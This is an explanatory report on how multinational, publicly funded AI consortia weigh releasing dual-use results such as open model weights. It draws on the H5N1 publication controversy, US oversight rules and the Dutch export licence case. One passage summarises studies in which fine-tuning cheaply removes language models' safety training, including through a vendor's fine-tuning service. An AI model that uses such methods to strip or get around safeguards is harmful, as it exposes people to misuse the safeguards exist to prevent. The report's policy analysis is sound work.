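# How multinational, publicly funded AI research consortia decide whether to publish dangerous results

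## What these consortia are and what they have to decide

A research consortium is a group of organisations from several countries that carry out one research project together under shared contracts. Governments fund many such projects, individually or through the European Union, and normally expect the results to be made public. In AI, the results include trained models as well as papers. A finding, dataset, program or model is dual-use if it has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. When a consortium produces a dual-use result, several contracts and the laws of several countries together determine who decides whether to publish it.

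Suppose that universities and companies in five countries have spent three years training a language model under a grant that promises open release. Two months before the release date, a team at one of the universities finds in testing that the finished model can guide a person with little training through breaking into widely used software. The university wants to wait. A company in the group wants to go ahead because its next product depends on the model. The coordinator, the partner that deals with the funder for the group, has a delivery date to meet. Nobody has broken a rule so far. Can the university stop the release, and if it can't, who can?

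### Four ways for governments to pay together

Much depends on how the money reaches the partners. In the simplest arrangement, the EU gives one grant to many organisations, as it does for OpenEuroLLM, a project to build language models for European languages. The project's website lists twelve universities and research organisations, including Charles University in Prague and the Jülich research centre in Germany, and a group of companies. The EU co-funds the project under a grant agreement, the contract between a funder and the organisations that receive its money. The partners also sign a consortium agreement with each other, which settles matters that the funder leaves to them.

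A joint call divides a project's funding among several national agencies. In 2025, the *Call for Project Proposals* from CHIST-ERA, a network of national research funders, put about €7.15 million into machine translation of scientific knowledge. Thirteen funders took part, from Belgium to Taiwan. A project needed at least three partners from three countries, and partners from one country could request no more than 60% of the money. One international panel ranked the proposals, but each national agency then paid its own team under its own grant agreement and rules. Five partners from five countries would therefore hold five grant agreements. The only contract they all had to sign was the consortium agreement, due within three months of the project's start.

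Under the memorandum between the CHIST-ERA funders, a steering committee with one representative per agency runs the call. Its main work is choosing projects. CHIST-ERA's general rules for running a project cover contracts, yearly reports and changes to the plan, but have no step for a result that turns out to be dangerous. A national agency may have its own procedure for this.

Governments can also pool computing time. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body, buys supercomputers that national centres operate. It controls between 35% and 50% of the machines' time and provides it free, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Any European organisation may apply to use this time for open-science research, meaning research whose results it makes openly available. Users generally promise to acknowledge the machines in their papers, help with events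 that spread the results and file a final report. For AI work, EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* is open to scientists and public bodies of every kind, and to companies that belong to an EU-funded research project. The provider's best chance to ask about danger is when it reviews the application, before training begins.

These two forms often overlap. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it had received more than 10 million hours on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, across four EuroHPC supercomputers. One project may therefore answer to both a grant officer and a computing provider.

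The fourth form is a network of state institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI (2026), its British member, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain became the network's coordinator when the members changed its name (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The network is a consortium only in a loose sense. Its members are arms of governments that together produce testing methods and results, so their decisions about publication concern what they learn about other people's models.

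### What there is to publish

A project that trains an AI model could publish at least five things: a paper, the code, the training data, the model weights and the test results. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Weights are called open if anyone may download them.

Model weights are easier to use than the other results a consortium might publish. Someone who reads about a method still needs data, computers and skill to reproduce it. OpenEuroLLM trained its first model, Prelude 9B, on 1,024 processors with about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and anyone can now get the trained model for free. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the model runs immediately with several common free programs. Hardware still limits who can run weights. *Beyond Release* (2025), a framework for access to AI systems, counts the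 necessary computing infrastructure as part of access, and finds that open and closed models face similar considerations by that measure. Hardware is a minor obstacle for a small model like Prelude and a real one for the largest models, though an attacker with money can overcome it.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a little further training, called fine-tuning, undoes this. The literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) includes an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens the safeguards, so users can do this by accident.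 Closed models can be affected too. Zhan and colleagues removed the safeguards from one through the fine-tuning service its developer sold, although a developer can shut down such a service.

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, gave the example in 2024 of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass copies directly to one another. Even if a website deletes its copy, the others keep circulating. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which experts from some 30 countries helped to write, adds that developers cannot make sure every copy receives a safety update either. The remaining control is the licence, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that it has much effect. They cite reports that Meta's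 models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

A consortium that withholds its model weights can release them later, but one that releases them can't take them back. This is a reason to wait when there is doubt, unless an equally capable model is already free to download, in which case waiting protects nobody and deprives the public of a useful tool. The *International AI Safety Report* describes wide agreement on judging releases by marginal risk, the amount by which a release raises or lowers a danger compared with what already exists. In the five-country example, the university's test therefore provides only half of the evidence, because the partners also need to know whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build up its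 ability to watch for change. Models have become far more capable since then, so NTIA's conclusion is more dated than its method.

Reporting that a model is good at something dangerous tells attackers which model to use, a problem researchers call an attention hazard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models let people with little training in bioscience match or beat experts on computer-based biology tasks. The researchers published despite the hazard because they reasoned that silence would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to build defences against it. This is a good argument for publishing findings, which defenders can act on, but it applies poorly to releasing model weights, which give attackers the ability itself.

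### Who has a say

The author makes the first decision by choosing what to write down. The author's university is the employer, may own the result, and may have an ethics or security office with a view on publication. Next, the contracts usually let other partners object to a publication for certain reasons. The coordinator usually has little power, despite the title. In CHIST-ERA projects, the coordinator is the single point of contact with the network and files the reports, while another person, the open science coordinator, plans publications and keeps track of embargoes. Neither has a general power to overrule a partner.

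Funders have most of their influence before the work begins, when they choose projects and write conditions into the grant. At this stage Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, checks proposals for security problems in a procedure called the security appraisal. If earlier steps flag a proposal, national security experts examine it in the last step, security scrutiny. National authorities can step in much later through export control law, which requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge leave a territory. The public-domain exemption excludes freely available information. A journal decides last, and can refuse a paper or ask for cuts.

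Model weights disrupt this order because they can be released without a journal. Partners can post a model on a hosting site such as Hugging Face the day they finish it, without it being seen by a reviewer or editor who might have raised a concern about a paper. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly, and they note that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous.

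### Between full publication and secrecy

Most of the practical choices lie somewhere in the middle, and they differ in how much the holder can still take back afterwards.

| Option | What outsiders get | What the consortium can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Paper, code, data, weights and test results | Nothing |
| Partial publication | The finding, without the details that would most help an attacker | It can add the details later |
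| Delay | Nothing until a set date or a repair | Everything, until that date |
| Staged release | The model or result in steps, with time to observe effects before the next step | The steps it has not yet taken |
| Hosted access | Answers from a model that stays on the consortium's own machines | Access, at any time |
| Managed access | Sensitive material, for applicants whom the holder has checked | Future access, though not copies already handed over |
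| Secrecy | Nothing | Everything |

Hosted access and managed access are both forms of what *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls structured access, meaning controlled use by a limited set of people instead of a general release. A consortium can also combine options by treating a model's abilities differently. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents perform biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, suggests curbing the ability to evade DNA order screening in every model, and offering tiered access to two other skills, designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots. Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on openness in general, and have developers release weights only where credible evidence shows that they can contain the risks.

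Consortia may struggle to sustain the middle options, a problem companies seldom face. A CHIST-ERA project lasts 24 or 36 months, but hosted access needs servers, and managed access needs someone to check applicants, for as long as anyone wants the model. That may be years after the grant has run out and the staff have left. Unless a partner or a public body takes over this work, the end of the project pushes the partners towards open release or secrecy, which cost almost nothing to maintain.

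### Two duties that pull apart

Public funders treat openness as the default. CHIST-ERA holds that the public should have free access to research it has paid for. Publications must be open access, software must carry an open-source licence, and the data behind a result must be available no later than the publication. CHIST-ERA defines data as any artefact that others need to reproduce a finding, which on a natural reading includes model weights. National agencies' requirements vary. Slovakia's agency does not require open access to publications or data, Estonia's makes both optional, and France's requires both. OpenEuroLLM promises models that are "truly open", with data, documentation and code.

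The same rules are much vaguer about the opposite duty, to avoid helping anyone cause serious harm. CHIST-ERA follows the EU principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". A team may hold back data or software for a "legitimate reason" if it states the reason, gives the conditions for access and publishes a description of what it has withheld. The open-science policy does not define a legitimate reason or name anyone to judge one. A team could probably use this exception whether it was worried about misuse or about a patent.

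SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that people can use civilian AI for cyberattacks, influence operations and weapons development, and that open release of very capable models could affect how states compete. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) argues that policy has not yet caught up with the spread of open models among malicious groups.

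There is little direct evidence of how consortia weigh the two duties in practice. Four searches in early December 2026, two of research preprints, one of the web and one of the news, found no publicly funded multinational consortium that had withheld AI model weights because it considered them dangerous. Such a case may well exist, since four searches are few and a group that quietly shelves a model has little reason to announce it.

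The examples on record are of consortia releasing their models openly. OpenEuroLLM released the weights, training data and code of Prelude 9B under a permissive licence. It said that the model has no safety filter and does not refuse requests, and advised against using it as a chatbot without further safety work. EuroLLM, another European project, offers its model as a fully accessible alternative to big companies' models, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*.

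The most likely explanation is that these models have not been strong enough to raise the question. OpenEuroLLM compares Prelude with open models of similar size, and a release at that level probably adds little to what an attacker can already download. This may not last. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that in 2024 open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If gaps of that size persist, a dangerous ability found in a company's closed model this year could appear in a freely downloadable one within two years. Until a consortium faces that choice in public, the evidence on how it would decide has to come from how virologists handled a dangerous paper, from companies that held models back, and from the contracts and laws that would bind the partners.

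## The H5N1 flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study how flu passes between people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, funded both projects. Neither team was a consortium in the full sense, but the Dutch project had a funder in one country, a laboratory in another and a journal independent of both. For about eight months it was unclear who would decide whether the Dutch paper would be published.

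H5N1 killed large numbers of poultry but only occasionally infected people, mostly those who worked close to birds. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the death rate among infected people at about 60%. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that many dispute this figure because it leaves out people who never saw a doctor. Until the ferret experiments, nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between mammals.

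Fouchier described the result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, about a month before the papers went to the journals. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He reportedly declined to name the exact mutations, according to *Avian Flu* (2012), a Biological Weapons Convention background paper for a meeting of the treaty's members. Other laboratories still learned that such a virus could be made, which no later decision about the paper could undo.

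### The first advice

Fouchier's paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. Before publication, both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that the US government set up after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Its members hold security clearances, which most scientists and journal editors do not. The board could only advise and had no legal power over the papers, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Accounts differ on who asked for the review. Epstein says US officials did, but according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* the journals' editors did.

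In December 2011 all 23 members of the board voted for partial publication. The journals would print the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and scientists with a legitimate need could get those details. The board worried mainly that someone would use the full papers to make a weapon, and thought this risk outweighed the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring birds. At first it was less worried that other laboratories would repeat the work and have an accident.

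The journals and the researchers agreed, although no law required them to. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government provide a written plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of an approved public grant after the authors had submitted them. Holtcamp describes an earlier case in which the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2005 not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway and argued in an editorial that open inquiry makes the public safer.

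In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They defended the work as safe and important but wanted to give governments time to respond to the public debate. The voluntary pause ended up lasting a year. It applied to new experiments and did not settle what to do with the two finished papers.

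### Why partial publication failed

On 16 and 17 February 2012, the WHO convened 22 experts in Geneva, including both lead researchers, officials from the NIH institute that had funded them and a member of the NSABB. The journals' editors also took part. According to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, the group agreed unanimously that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the withheld details. Most members therefore preferred full publication, after a delay in which officials would explain the research to the public. Paul Keim, the NSABB's chair, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the funding institute, did not support full publication.

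Sharing the withheld details would have been a form of managed access, requiring an institution to check applicants, bind them to secrecy and take responsibility for leaks. Some of the people with the strongest claim to the details were health officials in countries where the virus was endemic, outside the reach of American law. Ken Berns, a member of the NSABB, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". The board noted that many of the unsolved questions were legal.

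Without such a system, partial publication would have kept the details from health officials as well as attackers. That removed the main advantage of the December compromise, and *Science*'s condition could not be met.

In March the board urged the government to build a secure system for sharing sensitive findings, because it expected more dangerous results soon. Epstein lists ten policies and other measures from January 2012 to May 2024, and none created such a system. More than a decade later, however, an AI study on protein design appeared with managed access to its sensitive parts.

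Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, suspected that the Geneva group leaned towards openness from the start. He told CIDRAP that scientists dominated it and that the WHO had to protect a fragile agreement on sharing virus samples. He thought society should decide how safe is safe enough, not experts with a stake in the answer. This is a fair objection to the call for full publication, since Fouchier and Kawaoka, who led the two studies, were in the room. It is a weaker objection to the finding that nobody could share the details in time, because Keim and Fauci accepted that too.

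### The reversal

The US government then asked the NSABB to review revised versions of both papers. The board met on 29 and 30 March 2012, questioned the authors, and received unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified briefing. Under the test set out in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board favoured open communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant and near-term danger, or the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it.

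The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. It added that Fouchier's paper should not include anything that would help someone build a virus both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between mammals.

The two sides disagreed first about whether Fouchier's mutations had produced a virus that was both airborne and lethal. The majority thought they did not appear to have done so. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported that the revised paper made clear the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. The six dissenters thought that the altered viruses seemed as harmful as the original strain, and that the paper would be of immediate use to an attacker. Kawaoka had worked with less virulent strains, and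 the dissenters considered his paper less immediately dangerous.

The board also considered new information about the benefits of publication. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that his team had shown how few changes the viruses already circulating would need to spread between mammals. If the virus was that close, health officials had more reason to know what to look for. Board members also feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

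Berns said more bluntly that the board had found it "couldn't make redaction work". This was probably decisive for some members, but it can't explain the whole result. All 18 voters knew there was no way to share the details, and six still opposed publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. Those six disagreed with the majority about how dangerous the paper was and how soon it would be useful.

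NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April. The Dutch government, which had insisted on an export licence for Fouchier's paper, granted it a week later (CIDRAP, *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The arguments on each side

The best argument for publication was that laboratories testing samples from birds and pigs could watch for the mutations, and governments could use them to decide which vaccines to stockpile. Withholding the details might also have achieved little, because both teams had used well-known techniques and the board expected other laboratories to try similar experiments. Ron Atlas, a biologist at the University of Louisville, told Holtcamp that the United States can classify only its own research, so compulsory controls will not work for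 a worldwide science.

The NSABB's dissenters thought that the health benefits were real but distant. They argued that existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible virus in time to stop it, and that the virus might evolve differently in nature than it had in the laboratory. Watching for the published mutations could then distract from more important ones. An attacker, however, could use the paper straight away. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, argued that the scientists should never have done the experiments and that researchers left to themselves "will disregard the public interest".

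The dissenters had the better case on timing. But once a sharing system was not feasible, their position meant keeping the data, methods and conclusions from everyone, including the health officials the board had wanted to inform in December. The risk of an accident was an argument about whether to do such experiments at all. Leaving details out of a paper might discourage other laboratories from copying the work, but it doesn't reduce the risk from viruses already in storage.

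### Approved until it worked

Both projects had followed the required procedures. NIH had increased its spending on flu research from $196 million in 2006 to $261 million in 2007, partly out of concern about how bird flu might adapt and spread. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the people who reviewed and approved the two projects understood them to fit national and international research priorities. The NSABB found that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions, with periodic federal inspections.

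These checks concerned the value of the science and the safety of the laboratory. The trouble began after the experiments succeeded, when the researchers had written their papers, Fouchier had told a conference about one of them, and editors had copies of both. Holtcamp observes that once a manuscript exists, it is almost impossible to control its spread. The NSABB concluded that reviewers should identify such risks early in a project rather than when a paper is ready for a journal. According to Berns, the board had recommended such a policy six years before the government acted.

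Early review is difficult because reviewers have to predict a result. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a virus's properties before making it. Epstein replied that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether anyone should have started it.

NIH later tried a compromise in a grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan, which required the scientists to stop and report back if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. An AI consortium could similarly agree, before training starts, which test results would halt a release. In the example of the five-country language model, the university could then have cited that rule when its test result came back.

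### American rules since 2012

The US government has since concentrated on deciding which experiments to fund. On 29 March 2012, as the NSABB was meeting, it issued a policy for federally funded work with 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including H5N1. Agencies had to look for experiments that might, for example, make one of the agents more transmissible. If the researchers could not produce an acceptable plan for managing the risks, the agency could ask them to cut material from their publications voluntarily, classify the work or withhold funding. Epstein judges that the policy would have covered both ferret studies.

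In 2013 the health department added a stricter review, above the level of the funding agency, for H5N1 experiments of this type. One condition was that the researchers expected to share the results broadly, so the department should not fund an experiment too dangerous to publish. In 2017 the government softened the condition to require that results be "responsibly communicated", which Epstein reads as recognition that broad sharing could sometimes help with misuse.

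Laboratory accidents led to the next change. In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. A group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until there was a credible assessment of the risks. A rival group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was safe and essential. That October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, a loose term that covers any change giving an organism new or stronger properties.

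The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017 with a new framework. Reviewers had to consider, among other criteria, whether the virus was a credible source of a future pandemic and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

Only four proposals went through this review in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet when Gillum and colleagues surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein reasons that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of this research was escaping review.

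The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the earlier rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to Epstein, it required review only for research that would use or modify a pathogen. Training a computer model to design pathogens would not by itself have required review. Epstein also identifies a gap for pathogens that scientists might build without starting from an existing organism, which AI design tools may eventually make possible.

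The policy never took effect as planned. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

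The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. One of the seven is increased transmissibility, so a proposal like Fouchier's would almost certainly be ineligible today. If a project could make an agent more dangerous in one of these ways, a single independent body must review it and make a recommendation before an agency can fund it. Anyone who finds that funded work may have violated the ban must stop the work at once and report it within 24 hours.

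The policy is mild on publication. Authors must describe their precautions and the review their work has had if a journal asks. Editors "could consider" stricter review of risky papers. Research institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy doesn't name an official to decide which papers would do so. It also allows a project's safety plan to include warning publishers before submission, which would have given *Science* and *Nature* some notice in 2011.

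The ban exempts purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern". The rules do apply when a proposal includes making the designed agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines AI and biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not forbid using AI in hazardous biological projects. An international consortium that trained a biology model with American money would therefore more likely fall under the ban because of its partners than because of what the model could do.

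Scientists disagree about how the ban will work. The American Society for Microbiology said it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours tighter controls, thought the rules could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" in practice.

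Much depends on guidance that agencies still have to write. The independent review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' instructions to institutions by 17 November, but in early December there was no public notice that the government had met either deadline. The institutions' own review committees are due by 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers issued in July, keeps projects that NIH had already paused on hold until the agency's own requirements are ready.

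## The Dutch export licence for a scientific paper

The American board could only advise on Fouchier's paper, and *Science* could only choose whether to print it, but the Dutch government claimed the power to forbid its publication. The Netherlands had no law against publishing dangerous research, so ministers turned to export control and treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export that needed a licence. Their letters to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, are in its file on bird flu, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). In October 2015 the government told the Tweede Kamer that the licence was its only legal means of preventing publication.

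### How a manuscript becomes an export

The requirement came from EU Regulation 428/2009, which then governed exports of dual-use items from the EU. Each member state applied it through its own officials. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, explains how the regulation came to cover a scientific paper. Its first annex listed highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses, so exporting them needed a licence. The annex also covered "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Under the regulation, export included sending technology out of the EU by email, fax or other electronic means. On this reading, a detailed account of how to make H5N1 airborne was listed technology, and emailing it to an American editor was an export.

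The regulation exempted information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research". Fouchier thought both exemptions covered him. Enemark found no earlier case in Europe of a government requiring a permit before a researcher could submit a manuscript to an international journal. Anyone who exported without a licence, deliberately or through severe negligence, faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

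The requirement affected discussion of the paper well before anyone decided on publication. Geneva is outside the EU, so the Dutch government had to issue a licence, under strict conditions, before a small group of health experts could discuss the details at the WHO meeting there in February 2012. Foreign experts also needed special licences from the American and Dutch governments to read the revised papers when the NSABB met again in March. According to WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), they saw only paper copies, which they had to return.

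Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* that Fouchier said he was prepared to publish without a permit, but he eventually applied under protest. He had some reason to feel caught off guard, since he had sent the original version to *Science* the previous autumn and the government later acknowledged that it had told him about the requirement very late.

### The decision of April 2012

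Six ministers and state secretaries shared responsibility for the case. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer on 8 March 2012, an MP named Mulder said that if six were responsible, nobody was. Henk Bleker, the state secretary for economic affairs, had to decide on the licence by weighing the interests of health and science against the risks to security. The government saw four options: full publication, full details for a limited group, publication with parts left out, or no publication. It thought the Geneva meeting had covered only the health side because, by its account, no experts on security or weapons proliferation had attended.

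The government therefore held its own meeting in The Hague on 23 April. According to Bleker's report to the Tweede Kamer, thirty experts attended, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The journals and the governments of the United States, Japan, Britain, Vietnam and Indonesia also sent representatives. The last two had a stake because the virus material came from their countries. The meeting was meant to help the Dutch government make up its own mind, so the organisers did not ask for recommendations.

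The Dutch government, the only one claiming a legal power to stop the paper, granted the licence four days later. In a short letter to parliament, Bleker cited the favourable advice of the NSABB, an American board with no such power, and the American government's decision to follow that advice. The ministry's public statement added that he had looked especially at freedom of research, health and safety.

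Dutch politicians had anticipated this and disagreed about it. Edith Schippers, the health minister, told parliament in March that she felt uneasy about looking to an American board because the Netherlands had none. She wanted such judgments made internationally, or at least in Europe. Ormel, an MP, wanted a European board and thought scientists should follow the NSABB until one existed. Another MP, Van Gerven, favoured full publication and thought the Americans were oversensitive about viruses.

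Enemark mainly objects that the regulation gave the government only two choices, censorship or full publication, when nobody could measure the risks or the benefits. He proposes a licence for "targeted export". The government would first let the paper go abroad for peer review. If it then judged publication too risky, the researcher would name the people outside the EU who needed the findings, and the licence would cover only them. The government would also send the findings to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could accuse it of hiding weapons research.

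The licence for the Geneva meeting suggests that Dutch officials could already permit limited sharing, at least for one event. Like the Americans, they had no body to manage it on a larger scale. That would have taken considerable work, since Fouchier had estimated that he could share the details with more than 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts. The last step of Enemark's plan also seems hard to reconcile with its purpose. About 170 states belong to the convention, and a government worried about biological weapons might not want to send the methods to all of them.

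### What counts as basic research

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus MC, kept fighting the licence requirement after the paper appeared. It called the case a point of principle for scientific research, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). After the government rejected its formal objection in December 2012, the hospital went to the district court in Haarlem, which ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. The court reasoned that the regulation existed above all to stop the spread of weapons, so judges should read the exemptions narrowly.

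Fouchier's lawyer argued that the public-domain exemption applied because other scientists had already described the two methods the team combined, genetic engineering and passing the virus from ferret to ferret. The court replied that the study went beyond those methods by selecting and detailing the genetic changes that make H5N1 spread between mammals. Earlier papers showed how to look for such changes but not which ones worked. The court also took the willingness of *Science* to publish the paper as a sign that its content was new.

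Under this reasoning, the exemption would protect few new papers. Journal editors want new results, so almost any paper worth submitting would fail the test when submitted. Once a paper is published, its contents are in the public domain and the control no longer applies, so the licence can work only between writing and publication.

The regulation defined basic research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to achieve a specific practical aim. Fouchier said that he only wanted to understand how the virus could come to spread between mammals. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal". The court added that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic, because states would then be unable to meet their duty under UN Security Council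 Resolution 1540 to stop biological weapons from spreading.

The court was more convincing on who decides whether the exemption applies than on what counts as basic research. An export control would barely control anything if researchers could exempt themselves. But most experiments have an immediate target in the laboratory, and Fouchier's team made the virus airborne to learn whether the same could happen in nature. If reaching such a target makes research practical, little laboratory biology is basic. Fouchier had weakened his own case, though. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), noted in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* that Fouchier had elsewhere described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

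Others doubted that the distinction between basic and applied research was reliable enough for this purpose. The KNAW's *Bouwen aan biosecurity* (2013), a report on how to judge dual-use research, calls the line between the two fluid and advises examining both kinds where there is a security concern. Enemark points out that a scientist could call the same project applied to win public money and basic to avoid export control. He wants EU governments to agree on guidance.

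### An appeal that settled nothing

Erasmus MC appealed to the court in Amsterdam, which ruled in the summer of 2015. Enemark dates the ruling to 18 June, while other accounts date it a few days or weeks later. The judges declined to decide whether the research was basic or whether the regulation covered it. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received one, so they held that he had suffered no damage that a court could repair and had no remaining legal interest in the case. They concluded that the district court should never have heard the case, and set aside its judgment without replacing it.

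The government saw the outcome as a vindication, according to Arms Control Law. Van der Bruggen disagreed, and his slides for a treaty meeting that August, *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), list a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis for licensing publications. In the interview, he said most people nevertheless assumed the old rules still applied.

A researcher who wants a ruling now has few attractive ways to get one. If the researcher applies and receives the licence, the case ends, as it did for Fouchier. A researcher who is refused could sue, but Fouchier's case took about three years from the licence to the appeal ruling, and a paper loses much of its value in that time. Van der Bruggen thought a researcher could also go to court instead of applying. Publishing without a licence and contesting the requirement afterwards would risk prosecution. The government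 rarely has reason to refuse a licence, so the question may stay open for a long time.

### Hundreds of licences, or none

Fouchier warned CIDRAP that the district court's interpretation would apply throughout the EU, and that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would need permits. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, found it odd to apply rules for tangible goods to the experiments in a manuscript.

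The Dutch foreign ministry told Erasmus Magazine, for *No advisory committee for 'dangerous' research* (2015), that it had received no licence applications for scientific publications in 2014 or 2015. Fouchier's estimate was probably too high, because the regulation covered only information needed to make or use a listed item. Most papers about a dangerous virus, such as those tracking an outbreak, contain no such information. Some researchers who needed a licence may also never have applied, since they had to work out for themselves whether they needed one, as ministers told the Tweede Kamer in its 2015–16 session.

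Fouchier also criticised the EU's list. In 2013 he was planning similar work on H7N9, a bird flu that had infected 135 people in China that year and killed 43. H7N9 was not on the list, so he said the ruling did not apply to it. A control tied to a list of known pathogens can miss a new one when research on it is most sensitive. The KNAW reached a similar conclusion and argued that reviewers must also consider context, such as whether there is a recognisable threat.

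In 2015 the government conceded to parliament that the licence came too late to be a good tool, because the requirement arises only at the end of a project and involves no early assessment of risk. It had received a proposal for such an assessment almost two years earlier.

### The commission that the Academy wanted

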